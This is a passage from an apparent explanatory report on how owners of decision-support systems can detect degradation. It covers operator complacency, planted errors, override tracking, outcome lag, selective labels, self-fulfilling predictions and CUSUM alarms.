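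The Paderborn researchers also tested a simple remedy. They told a randomly chosen group to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. This gave no reliable benefit, and the instruction helped in only one of the four experiments. Overall, the cautious group gained slightly less from the advice, mainly because they used correct advice less, while wrong advice hurt them about as much as it hurt everyone else. The researchers mention another study in which a disclaimer did reduce over-reliance, but that disclaimer stayed on the screen throughout, so a single warning at the start or in a training course may not be enough.

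In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) used tasks closer to professional work. Fifteen people used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks while a researcher secretly planted flaws in some of its answers. Eight of the participants had a background in the field. The software estimated how much each person trusted the chatbot, mostly from whether they accepted its answers and partly from their ratings. In 16 of 25 cases, the estimate did not change after the quality dropped. This happened with both experts and non-experts. Among the non-experts doing financial tasks, estimated trust rose slightly on average.

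Participants had extra help noticing flaws, because the screen showed a trustworthiness score for the chatbot that fell whenever the researcher recorded a flaw. Some reacted, including one participant without legal training who carried on as before after the first flaw but gave a lower rating after the next. The study was small and was meant to test the software, not to measure how people behave in general. A researcher also judged how serious each flaw was, so some flaws may have been too slight for anyone to care about.

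Long professional experience seems to help people resist individual AI errors. Liu also reanalysed a 2025 study in which 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology each made 24 judgements, five of them with misleading advice from an AI. On those five, their accuracy fell from 51.0% before they saw the advice to 43.9% after. In a similar study, 244 people without special expertise judged art, and misleading advice lowered their accuracy from 51.2% to 34.0%.

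Expertise may not explain the whole difference, since the tasks were different too. The dermatology group also tended to reject good advice. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the AI's answer only about 10% of the time, compared with 31% in the art study. Part of their resistance may therefore have been a general reluctance to change their minds, which protects people from bad advice but also keeps them from using good advice. The study also could not show whether they would have noticed the AI getting worse, because the bad advice was not part of a decline in its performance.

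Operators who notice that results have got worse may still blame the wrong cause. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) analysed how 26 people played a naval battle game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Players allocated aircraft once a minute for up to seven minutes, and each decision affected the later ones. They changed their approach more after bad results than after good ones, but they often failed to identify which decisions had caused the bad results and tended to blame one of the advisers without good grounds. Hospital staff who get alerts from several systems could easily do the same.

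### Why call screeners did better

Staff at a child-welfare hotline coped much better with faulty recommendations. Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20 by the estimated risk that a child will have to leave home. The tool flags cases that score 18 or more, and screeners need a supervisor's approval to close those without an investigation. Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a technical glitch had been distorting some scores because database queries wrongly returned zeros.

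In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions up to December 2017. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score was too low, and about 30% of the others. Their choices to investigate the underrated cases were mostly sound, since the county offered services to more than half of those families, compared with 15% for other cases in the same range.

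Screeners were also less likely to follow a mistaken flag. They investigated 57% of mistakenly flagged cases, compared with 66% of all flagged cases. The expanded version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, is more cautious about this result. Only 41 cases had a mistaken flag, and there were signs that the flags led screeners to open some needless investigations. The evidence that people resisted the tool is therefore good for scores that were too low but weak for scores that were too high.

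De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the screeners did well, though they could not test them separately. The screeners heard what the caller said and could open the county's records, which still held the correct information. A chess player in the experiment had only the board, which the AI had already analysed, and the Paderborn participants had only the image. Operators are much better able to catch an error if they have information that has not passed through the faulty system.

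The screeners had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and the researchers wonder whether people hired later would do as well. Experience cannot be the whole explanation, because misleading advice still swayed some people with long experience in dermatology. The county also expected screeners to treat the score as one consideration among several, and they could reject even a flagged recommendation if a supervisor agreed.

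In the chess experiment, Liu tracked whether people adapted after a decline, while the hotline study examined whether screeners made good decisions on individual cases with wrong scores. A screener could do that by judging that a call sounded worse than its score, without suspecting that the software had misread the records. The glitch was also not random. Cases with scores that were too low tended to be riskier, so even a screener who ignored the tool would have investigated more of them.

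The screeners' overrides protected many families from the glitch, but they do not seem to have exposed it. De-Arteaga and colleagues write that the screeners might have detected the glitch if the tool had displayed the information behind each score, which implies that they did not. The researchers add that this display could also have made things worse if screeners had trusted it and stopped opening the original records. Good overrides can make a fault harder to find, because they prevent some of the bad outcomes that would have led someone to investigate.

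### Complacency

People tend to check a system less as it becomes more reliable. Researchers call it complacency when someone watches an automated system less closely than they should, and so misses its failures or reacts to them late. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew et al., 2019) reviews the older experiments that provide much of the evidence. In one, people who also had manual tasks were most complacent when the automated aid was highly and constantly reliable, but its reliability made no difference when watching the aid was their only task.

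In another experiment, people detected more failures when the aid was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the whole task by hand. In eye-tracking studies, people who missed failures had looked less at the relevant part of the screen. Two research teams moved the monitoring display to the centre of the screen, but this did not solve the problem. Both experts and novices became complacent.

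This behaviour may be reasonable from the operator's point of view. Suppose a nurse takes two minutes to check each recommendation. If the system is wrong one time in ten, checking everything finds an error every 20 minutes on average. If it is wrong one time in 100, each error takes 200 minutes to find, and a busy nurse has better uses for that time. The nurse also gets less practice at recognising mistakes, because at ten recommendations a day the more accurate system makes a mistake only about once every ten days.

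If the better system later degrades until 5% of its recommendations are wrong, errors will be five times as common, but operators will have stopped checking for them. So an owner can't assume that operators who caught errors in the first month will still catch them in the third year. Operators may also lose the skill to decide without the system, which matters most when the owner has to switch it off.

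None of the recent experiments described above followed people through months of reliable advice, when complacency should be at its worst. It is also unclear how far the older results apply to operators who must respond to each recommendation, since participants in those studies could look away from the aid. Gaube and colleagues nonetheless say that people are bad at long periods of passive monitoring. They add that productivity targets that reward staff for accepting recommendations quickly can discourage checking.

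### Recording a judgement before the advice appears

A supervisor can find out how much a system influences operators by asking them to enter their own judgement before they see the recommendation. The chess and dermatology studies did this, and Liu bases several measures on it. For cases where the advice was wrong, Liu estimates how much damage it did by comparing the share of right answers before and after people saw it.

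Without the earlier judgement, a supervisor could blame the system for errors that come from the difficulty of the task. In an experiment Liu describes, 258 people planned trips with help from an AI. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct final answers ranged from 20.9% to 72.1% across six versions of the task, but most of that variation was already present in people's first answers. On average, 47.3% of first answers and 45.7% of final answers were correct, so the wrong advice did little harm.

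Liu's measures require the right answers, which may take weeks to arrive. An owner can count disagreements between operators and the system immediately, but the usefulness of that count depends on how accurate the operators are. Suppose that operators make a yes-or-no judgement and are right 80% of the time on their own, and that their errors are independent of the tool's. When 10% of the tool's recommendations are wrong, operators disagree with it in 26% of cases. When 15% are wrong, they disagree in 29%. If the operators were right 95% of the time, disagreement would rise from 14% to 18.5%, which is easier to detect. If they were only guessing, they would disagree half the time however often the tool was wrong.

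Recording a first judgement does not by itself prevent bad decisions. The chess players chose a good move about as often as before and then gave it up for a bad suggestion. Fogliato and colleagues describe the evidence on asking for people's judgement first as mixed. The extra step also takes time, so a supervisor may prefer to use it for a random sample of cases, which would still produce a steady supply of comparisons.

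### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure what operators catch is to plant errors among their cases. The supervisor already knows the right answers, so there is no outcome lag. Researchers used planted errors in the chess, dermatology, Paderborn and chatbot studies, so the method works in experiments, but those studies do not show how well it works during normal operation in a hospital or benefits office.

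Planted errors could do harm in live work. Someone has to withdraw a false sepsis score before the patient gets antibiotics, and if the score hides a real case, the delay could be dangerous. Replaying old cases in training is safer, though people may be more alert when they know it is an exercise. In live work the supervisor should probably tell operators that some errors are planted, without saying which. This might make them more alert, but that would be a benefit while the planting continued.

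Planted errors should resemble real faults. If the supervisor plants only absurd recommendations, such as a mammogram for a baby boy, the test will show little more than whether staff notice absurd recommendations. A better set would include scores that are moderately too low and cases where an expected alert doesn't appear, since users rarely report missing alerts.

A supervisor can get a rough estimate by planting a modest number of errors. If operators catch 20 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 40%, give or take about 14 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that operators miss many errors, but not to compare individual operators, who would each see only a few.

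Operators could score perfectly on planted errors by rejecting everything, so the supervisor also has to measure how they respond to good recommendations. In the art study, Liu found that people who did better with bad advice tended to do worse with good advice, with a correlation of −0.42. Liu therefore recommends reporting both results, along with how people performed before the advice got worse.

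To test whether operators recognise a pattern, the supervisor needs a run of cases. The supervisor could have operators work through old cases in which the share of wrong recommendations rises partway through from 10% to 15%, and ask them at intervals whether anything has changed. The Paderborn results suggest that many people would not notice a decline in accuracy that small. If the operators don't, the owner will need statistics from many operators to detect it.

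Planted errors can also show whether training works. Liu reanalysed an experiment in which 249 people solved logic problems with help from an AI, and some took a tutorial. Among those who had misjudged their own performance, the tutorial reduced the average misjudgement from 1.67 to 1.14. But it made no clear difference to how often they got the right answer when the AI misled them, so a supervisor who checked only how well staff judged their own performance would have considered the tutorial a success.

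### Tracking overrides

Most decision-support systems can record when operators override a recommendation, so the override rate is easy to collect. A sudden change in it is a good reason to investigate, but the rate can stay nearly the same even when the quality of the system changes.

Hotline screeners overrode 34% of all flags and 43% of the mistaken ones. At those rates, if the share of mistaken flags rose from almost none to half, the override rate would rise only from about 34% to 38.5%. The 43% figure comes from very few cases, so the real change could be larger or smaller. But when operators override many good recommendations and accept many bad ones, their override rate is a weak signal of mistaken recommendations.

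The override rate can also change when the system has not. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025), people who were confident in their own judgement accepted 16% of an AI's recommendations. Less confident people accepted more, including 39.8% from an AI that was right only 51% of the time. If a hospital hires many new nurses who are unsure of themselves, its override rate could fall while its system gets worse. Complacency could have the same effect.

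A steady override rate therefore does not guarantee that the system is still working well. Ding and colleagues based their trust estimate mainly on whether people accepted the chatbot's answers, and the estimate showed no effect from most of the planted flaws. An owner watching a similar figure on a dashboard would have seen no sign of those flaws.

The rate is more useful if the owner compares the same operators over time and separates different kinds of case, because an overall average can hide a fault that affects one clinic or one range of scores. Asking operators why they disagreed also helps. Analysts found five of the 68 faults collected by Wright and colleagues by reading the reasons users had typed. A choice between "the recommendation is wrong" and "the recommendation is right but I can't follow it" would separate doubts about the system from practical obstacles, such as a lack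 of beds.

### Giving operators a way to report

A reporting route is worth having because users revealed so many of the known faults. There is much less evidence on how to design one, because the experiments above tested people's decisions, not whether they would report a problem. Still, the findings suggest some features.

Reporting an error has to be quick. In the hypothetical hospital, the owner gets 20 extra reports in 20 days if operators report half of the errors they notice, but only two if they report one in 20. A button beside the recommendation could automatically send the case, time and system version, so the operator would only need to add a sentence.

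The form should ask operators to describe what they saw rather than diagnose the cause. The players in Parakh and Feigh's experiment often blamed the wrong adviser, and users' complaints about Claude in 2025 contradicted one another. An engineer can investigate if an operator writes that a patient with normal blood pressure got a sepsis score of 80, but may search in the wrong place if the operator writes only that the sepsis model is broken.

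One named person should read all the operators' reports together. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found that two people shared responsibility for oversight and that each might leave the work to the other. Reports could go unread in the same way if a hospital and its vendor share responsibility for them.

Without replies, operators do not learn whether they were right. Gaube and colleagues list feedback on past outcomes among the things that help people interpret warning signs. A nurse who learned from a reply that four colleagues had reported the same problem might conclude that the system was at fault, whereas the chess players tended to blame themselves. If the recommendation was correct, an explanation could make the nurse's next report more accurate. Replies could plausibly also lead people to report more often, but these studies did not test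 this.

A lack of reports can mean that the system is working, that nobody has noticed a fault, or that the reporting route has failed. An owner can distinguish these by planting an error and timing how long someone takes to report it and how long the responsible person takes to respond. If a month passes with no report, the owner should not rely on operators to report a real fault of that kind any sooner.

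## Working out when outcomes become known

When operators don't report a decline, the owner has to look for it in the outcomes of past decisions, which can take a long time to become known. The outcome lag is 14 days in the hypothetical hospital, but a lender may wait three years to learn whether a loan was sound, and some outcomes are never discovered.

### Finding the outcome and its date

An owner can work out the lag for a particular system in three steps:

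1. Name the outcome that would show a recommendation to be wrong. "The patient got worse" is too vague, because two reviewers could disagree about it. "Staff moved the patient to intensive care within 24 hours" is something a clerk could check.
2. Find out when that outcome enters a record that the owner can search. The simplest way is to take decisions from a period long past, count the days until each outcome appeared, and note the day by which 90% of them had.
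3. List the cases whose outcome nobody will ever record, such as the loans a lender refused.

Published figures give a rough idea of what to expect. For hospitals, the table below uses Kopanitsa's lags for clinical systems. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives typical ranges of 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) puts card fraud at days or weeks. The two fraud figures are compatible if the shorter is the time until a customer complains and the longer is the time until the bank settles the dispute.

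The lag is harder to state for courts and child welfare. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) studies bail judges, who try to release defendants who will attend court and stay out of trouble before trial. A judge can't be sure that a released defendant has done both until the case ends. At a child-welfare hotline, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), the outcome becomes known only if staff decide to investigate the call. The entry for military targeting is based on reasoning rather than a study.

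| Task | Outcome that tests the recommendation | Usual lag | Cases that leave no usable outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical deterioration | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 24 to 72 hours | Patients whom early treatment may have kept stable | Kopanitsa |
| Sepsis | Clinical diagnosis of sepsis | 3 to 14 days | Patients whom staff treated before sepsis developed | Kopanitsa |
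| Diagnosis | Confirmed diagnosis | 2 to 8 weeks | Patients whom nobody sent for testing | Kopanitsa |
| Card fraud | Customer's complaint, then the result of the dispute | Days or weeks, then 30 to 180 days | Blocked payments, unless the customer objects | Solozobov |
| Loan default | Default or full repayment | 12 to 36 months | Refused applicants | Solozobov |
| Bail | Missed court date or new arrest before trial | Up to the end of the case | Detained defendants | Angelova and colleagues |
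| Child welfare | Later harm to the child, or removal from home | Depends on how long the agency follows each family | Calls that staff closed without an investigation | *Leveraging Expert Consistency* |
| Military targeting | Whether the target was what the system took it for | Depends on when someone can inspect the site | Rejected targets, and sites nobody can reach | Inference |

### What sets the lag

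Some of the delay comes from waiting to see whether the predicted event happens. If a system predicts whether a patient will need intensive care in the next 24 hours, nobody can tell whether its prediction for a patient who remains stable was right until those hours have passed. The rest comes from establishing and recording what happened. The sepsis system in Kopanitsa's study looked only 6 to 12 hours ahead, but its outcomes took days to become known. Some of that delay is unavoidable because laboratories need days to grow bacteria from blood samples. Clinicians also take time to write down a diagnosis, and a hospital could shorten that delay by paying someone to review a sample of charts every few days.

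A bank learns that its system missed a fraud when the cardholder notices the charge and complains. If the cardholder never reads the statement, the bank keeps counting the payment as genuine. People whom a system wrongly accuses can also reveal its mistake by appealing, but only if they hear about the accusation in time, which was the problem in Michigan.

Someone then has to decide who is right. Banks investigate disputed payments, courts hear cases, and reports of suspected money laundering can take years to resolve, according to Solozobov.

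The definition of an outcome can also set a minimum delay. If a lender counts a loan as in default once the borrower is 90 days behind, no loan can be counted as in default in its first 90 days. Good outcomes usually take longer to confirm than bad ones. A three-year loan, for example, is certain to be sound only after the last payment. Kopanitsa gives a lag of 7 to 30 days for a system that predicts harm within 30 days of a scan. The lower figure can apply only to patients who came to harm, since nobody can confirm before day 30 that a patient stayed well for 30 days.

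Outcomes arrive gradually, so comparing a recent month with an older one can make a worsening system look better. Suppose a fraud system misses 20 frauds a month, and customers report half of them within 30 days and the rest over the next three months. If the system degrades and misses 30 frauds in a month, the bank will have 15 reports for that month after 30 days, compared with 20 for each of the older months with complete reports. The bank should instead compare how many reports each month had after the same number of days. Each older month had only 10 reports after 30 days, so 15 is an increase.

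### Refused loans and other missing outcomes

When a lender refuses a loan, no one ever learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is a recorded outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, explains that human decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe, so the observed cases are not a random sample of all cases.

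This matters for detecting degradation because only one of the two kinds of error leaves a trace. In the invented example below, a lender gets 1,000 applications a month, and 780 of the applicants would repay. Its scoring system then degrades and starts giving many sound applicants low scores.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, and repaid | 630 | 540 |
| Accepted, and defaulted (visible errors) | 70 | 60 |
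| Refused, but would have repaid (hidden errors) | 150 | 240 |
| Refused, and would have defaulted | 150 | 160 |
| Default rate the lender can measure | 10% | 10% |
| All errors | 220 | 300 |

The lender sees the same default rate as before and ten fewer bad loans, although the number of wrong decisions has risen by more than a third. The only clue is that it accepted 600 applicants instead of 700, which could also happen in a month with weaker applicants.

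Real lenders can refuse far more people than this. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses public files from LendingClub, a US online lender. Of 390,644 applications from 2012, LendingClub turned down 337,277 and issued loans for the other 53,367. Of those loans, 8,644 (about 16%) ended in default. Based on these records, the default rate for all applicants could have been anywhere from 2%, if everyone refused would have repaid, to 89%, if none of them would have.

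Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about the applicants the lender refused. Credit analysts have long estimated how such applicants would have repaid from how accepted applicants did, a practice called reject inference. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) cites a test of the practice by Crook and Banasik, who found that its main assumption holds only under narrow conditions. The two groups' records may also not be comparable, because LendingClub's files give the amount that refused applicants requested, while the credit department may already have reduced the amount recorded for an issued loan.

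In medicine, outcomes are usually missing for people the system did not flag. Doctors confirm a disease only in patients they send for a definitive test, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that medical statisticians have studied the resulting error, verification bias, since at least 1983. Suppose 100 patients with a heart attack come to a hospital and a system flags 60 of them. Staff test all 60, but only ten of the 40 it missed. The hospital then knows of 70 heart attacks, 60 of them flagged, so the system seems to catch 86% of cases when it catches 60%. If staff come to trust the system, grow complacent and test only four of the patients it missed, they catch fewer of its errors and its apparent success rate rises to 94%.

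Fraud investigators have a similar problem. Insurers typically investigate the claims their model rates most likely to be fraudulent. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that an insurer that always does this may never learn the true pattern of fraud, however many claims it investigates. If the model wrongly rates claims from one region as honest, nobody investigates them, so the insurer never gets evidence that the rating is wrong.

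### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Even complete outcome data can be misleading, because operators act on predictions and can change what happens. Feng and colleagues describe an alert that warns that a patient's blood pressure will soon drop. Staff give the patient fluids, and half an hour later the pressure is normal. Nobody can tell from that patient's record whether the alert was wrong or the treatment worked.

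Suppose the system raises 100 such alerts, and 60 of the patients would have had an episode of low blood pressure if left alone. Staff treat everyone, and the treatment prevents half of the episodes. Only 30 patients then have an episode, so the alerts look 30% accurate when they were 60% accurate. If staff improve and prevent 45 episodes, the apparent accuracy falls to 15%. Feng and colleagues conclude that the more effective such a system is, the faster it will seem to degrade. But if tired staff start to ignore the alerts, more episodes occur and the alerts seem to get more accurate.

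Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, recommend recording how consistently clinicians follow a model's recommendations. A model that appears inaccurate may be succeeding if clinicians usually follow its advice, but success is an unlikely explanation if they ignore it.

Conversely, a pessimistic forecast can look right because people believed it. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model gives 9% to a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The patient gets no ECMO and dies, as forecast. If engineers retrain the model on such deaths, it may predict 0% for the next such patient, even if ECMO has since improved.

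Doctors make comparable decisions often enough for this to be a practical problem. *Burying our mistakes* reports that as many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and that such decisions are strongly associated with a doctor's low estimate of the patient's chances. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 people hospitalized after a cardiac arrest. Nobody can know whether 1,429 of them would have recovered, because staff limited their treatment or another fatal problem, such as organ failure, came first. Earlier researchers often counted such patients as having bad outcomes, so a model built on those records largely learns when doctors tend to stop treatment rather than who could recover.

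The forecast may also have been right. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it happens, as when a patient who would have died anyway dies after doctors withdraw treatment. The records look the same in both cases. If a model forecasts death for 100 patients, 20 of whom would have recovered with treatment, and doctors stop treating all 100 and they all die, the model's measured accuracy is 100% instead of 80%.

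### Accurate models that do harm

A model can even score better after launch because it is harming patients. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe the conditions for this in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then treats only the patients with the better forecast, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has stopped treating the patients who benefited most.

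These invented numbers show what happens to the model's score:

| Tumour growth | Patients | Predicted to survive | Survivors before launch | Survivors after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Fast | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

The new policy causes 20 additional deaths within six months. Yet the AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the gap between the two groups has widened and the model now ranks patients more accurately. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would wrongly conclude that the policy was working.

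Van Amsterdam and colleagues define a model as self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after launch, and as harmful if a group of patients does worse than under the old policy. They then prove when the two coincide in a simple setting, where patients fall into two groups and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. Only one group's treatment changes at launch. A higher AUROC means that the groups' outcomes have moved apart, so either the group with the better outlook has improved or the other has got worse. Whether that is good depends on which group's treatment changed:

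| New policy | Old policy | If the AUROC rises, the model did | If the AUROC falls, the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat only patients with a good forecast | Treat everyone | Harm | Good |
| Treat only patients with a good forecast | Treat no one | Good | Harm |
| Treat only high-risk patients | Treat everyone | Good | Harm |
| Treat only high-risk patients | Treat no one | Harm | Good |

An alert that prompts a new treatment for high-risk patients belongs in the last row, so its owner should hope to see AUROC fall. The researchers suggest that this possibility may help explain the poor results of the first Epic Sepsis Model, though they did not test whether it does. Their simulations also show that harmful models can gain more than 0.1 in AUROC without extreme treatment effects.

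Calibration reveals the harm in the cancer example, because the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% survive. But calibration is not a simple test of quality either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after launch, it made no difference to patients' outcomes. If it is well calibrated before launch, each group's prediction matches its outcome under the old treatment. If it is still well calibrated afterwards, the same prediction matches the outcome under the new treatment. The two outcomes must then be equal, so either the group's treatment did not change or the change had no effect. A useful model should therefore become less well calibrated after launch, and its owner then has to work out whether patients are doing better or the model is getting worse.

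The table of good and harmful models is of limited use for that. It applies only if the mix of patients stays the same and the hospital once treated everybody alike. A broken data feed could also lower the AUROC, just as a successful treatment does. The researchers recommend the table only for judging, after the fact, a model that was deployed without a proper trial.

### Performative prediction

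Performative prediction is the general theory of forecasts that affect what they forecast. It goes back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a public economic forecast changes people's behaviour and so undermines itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, recount the reply that Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave in 1954. Let R(p) be the share of cases in which an event happens after a forecaster publishes the probability p. If R is continuous, then R(p) = p for at least one p, so a public forecast can still come true.

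In a hospital, a forecast can match the observed rate while understating the risk without treatment. Suppose 60% of a group of patients would have an episode of low blood pressure if untreated, and staff treat more of them when the published risk p is higher, so that the observed rate is R(p) = 0.6 − 0.4p. A forecast of 60% would look far too high because only 36% of patients would have an episode, while a forecast of about 43% would look perfect because it would match the observed rate. The owner of the second model would see no reason to change it and would never learn that the untreated risk was 60%.

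*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to machine learning. A model θ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average error on D(θ), the data that results when people use θ. Repeated retraining can lead to such a model, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare to an echo chamber. Another model might have a lower error once people used it, but we usually cannot tell this from the existing data.

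Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also point out two ways to reduce the error. An owner can fit the model better to the world as it is, or steer the world towards outcomes that are easier to predict. The hospital that stops treating everyone with a poor forecast is steering, whether it means to or not. Deaths there become highly predictable, so the model's error falls although the model has not improved.

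A lender faces both difficulties at once. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies models that change who applies or how they behave, in settings where outcomes become known only for the people the model accepts.

### Making random exceptions

The most reliable way to recover missing outcomes is to make some decisions at random. The lender in the example could approve 30 of its 300 refused applicants each month by lottery. About 15 would default, so the information would cost the lender those losses, less the interest from the other 15. The lender would learn that about half of the people it refuses would repay, give or take 18 percentage points. After the system degrades, the true share is 60%. One month's lottery is too small to reveal that change, so the lender would have to combine several. It would also still have to wait the usual 12 to 36 months for the loans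 to run.

Insurers can compromise between learning and catching fraud. *Consistency of Selection Strategies* describes a rule that picks claims at random but gives likelier frauds a higher chance of selection. The insurer must then correct for the uneven chances when it estimates how common fraud is, for example by counting a claim that had a one-in-ten chance of selection as ten claims.

The equivalent for an alert is to withhold it for a few patients chosen at random. If the blood pressure system raises 1,000 alerts a month and the hospital withholds 50 of them, it can estimate the system's accuracy to within about 14 percentage points. But about 30 of those 50 patients would have an episode, and the usual treatment would have prevented 15 of those episodes. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes this practice as a randomised trial that never ends, and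 says it becomes harder to defend as clinicians come to rely on the tool as standard care. According to Feng and colleagues, hospital quality programmes normally consider only minor departures from standard care, so many would probably refuse to withhold alerts.

Before launch, a hospital can run the system silently, hiding its predictions from everyone who treats patients so that the predictions can't alter outcomes. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends this as a way to check accuracy at a particular site and estimate how many alerts staff will get. But the hospital learns only how the system performed before launch, and any later comparison has to allow for the effects of treatment.

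Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour a cluster-randomised trial for finding out whether a system helps patients, in which some caregivers get the model and others don't. This measures patients' outcomes directly, so it doesn't matter that treatment distorts the model's accuracy. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that it is the gold standard, but warn that such trials are expensive and can take several years, by which time the model or the patients may have changed. A trial can therefore show that a system was worth introducing, but it is too slow to help an owner notice that the system is getting worse.

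### Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

An easier method uses existing differences between decision-makers. Some judges release more defendants than others, and some loan officers approve more loans. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) notes that an outcome missing under one decision-maker might have been observed under another.

Angelova and colleagues used this idea to study bail in a large American city where judges see an algorithm's risk score. Defendants there reach judges more or less at random, so each judge's defendants are similar on average. Suppose that judges who release 70% of defendants see misconduct in 10% of those they release, judges who release 80% see 12%, and judges who release 90% see 14%. Extending the line to a judge who released everyone gives 16%, so 16 of every 100 defendants would miss court or be arrested again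 if released. When a judge releases 70 of the 100, seven of those 16 are among the people released. The other nine must be among the 30 detained, and the remaining 21 detainees would have caused no trouble.

The researchers repeated this kind of estimate at many cut-off scores to compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% of judges made overrides no better than random ones. The other tenth did better, apparently because they made good use of information the algorithm didn't have. Human correction looks much worse here than at the Allegheny County hotline, but the bail algorithm was working normally, while the hotline's tool was faulty.

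The method puts nobody at extra risk, but it needs many decision-makers, a nearly random division of cases among them, and some who are lenient enough that the line doesn't have to extend far. The result also depends on the line being straight, or on the analyst choosing the right curve. The method fails when everyone follows the system. If no loan officer ever approves an applicant with a score below 600, the lender has no lenient officer to learn from and must go back to making random exceptions.

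### Following up the cases that people refused

Sometimes the owner can find out what happened after a rejection. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* does this for software that trades cryptocurrency tokens, because a token's price remains public after the software declines to buy it. Refused loan applicants are harder to follow because the loan was never made. A lender could ask a credit bureau whether they repaid a loan from someone else, but that loan might have been smaller or more expensive, and applicants who found no other lender would still be missing from the data. Even a token's later price isn't exactly what it would have been if the software had bought the token.

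When an outcome cannot be observed, experts can estimate what would have happened. For the cardiac arrest patients, Shen and colleagues used assessments from Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*. Three to five experts read a summary of each case and chose one of seven ranges for the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. The 1,429 cases required at least 4,287 assessments, and the researchers do not suggest that every hospital should collect them routinely. The experts can share the pessimism that led the original doctors to stop treatment, so their estimates are evidence of what experts believe and cannot replace observed outcomes.

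Statistical adjustment needs no extra reviewers. Analysts can try to estimate what would have happened without treatment from past records of similar patients whom staff did not treat. This works only if the records contain everything that influenced the decision to treat, but doctors often notice things at the bedside that nobody records. Feng and colleagues add that, for continuous monitoring, such assumptions must always hold, and they consider the problem unsolved.

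Shen and colleagues suggest that developers at least report a model's results separately for patients with real outcomes and patients with only expert estimates. When they did so, models with similar AUROCs on patients with real outcomes gave quite different forecasts for the others. Bringing their own model closer to the experts' estimates generally made it less accurate for the patients whose outcomes were certain.

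## Setting a statistical alarm and calculating its delay

Once outcomes arrive, the owner has to decide whether a run of wrong recommendations is due to chance or degradation. In the hypothetical hospital, that means distinguishing an error rate of 15% from the usual 10%. A control chart combines evidence from many cases and raises an alarm when the evidence of degradation is strong enough. The owner can estimate in advance how long the chart will take to detect a decline of a given size.

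### How a CUSUM chart works

In the 1920s Walter Shewhart introduced charts that compare each measurement or batch with fixed limits. These charts don't use earlier results, so they are slow to reveal small declines. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which carries evidence forward from one case to the next.

The owner first chooses two error rates: the usual one (here 10%) and the one worth catching (15%). Each known outcome then gets a score, called a log-likelihood ratio. It is the natural logarithm of the outcome's probability at the bad rate divided by its probability at the usual rate:

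- A wrong recommendation scores ln(0.15 / 0.10) = +0.405.
- A right recommendation scores ln(0.85 / 0.90) = −0.057.

The chart adds each score to a running total, but never lets the total fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + score)

An alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold, h. If five recommendations turn out right, wrong, right, wrong and right, the total goes 0, 0.405, 0.348, 0.753, 0.696. One wrong recommendation raises the total about as much as seven right ones lower it, so the total tends to fall when the error rate is below about 12.4% and to climb when it is above.

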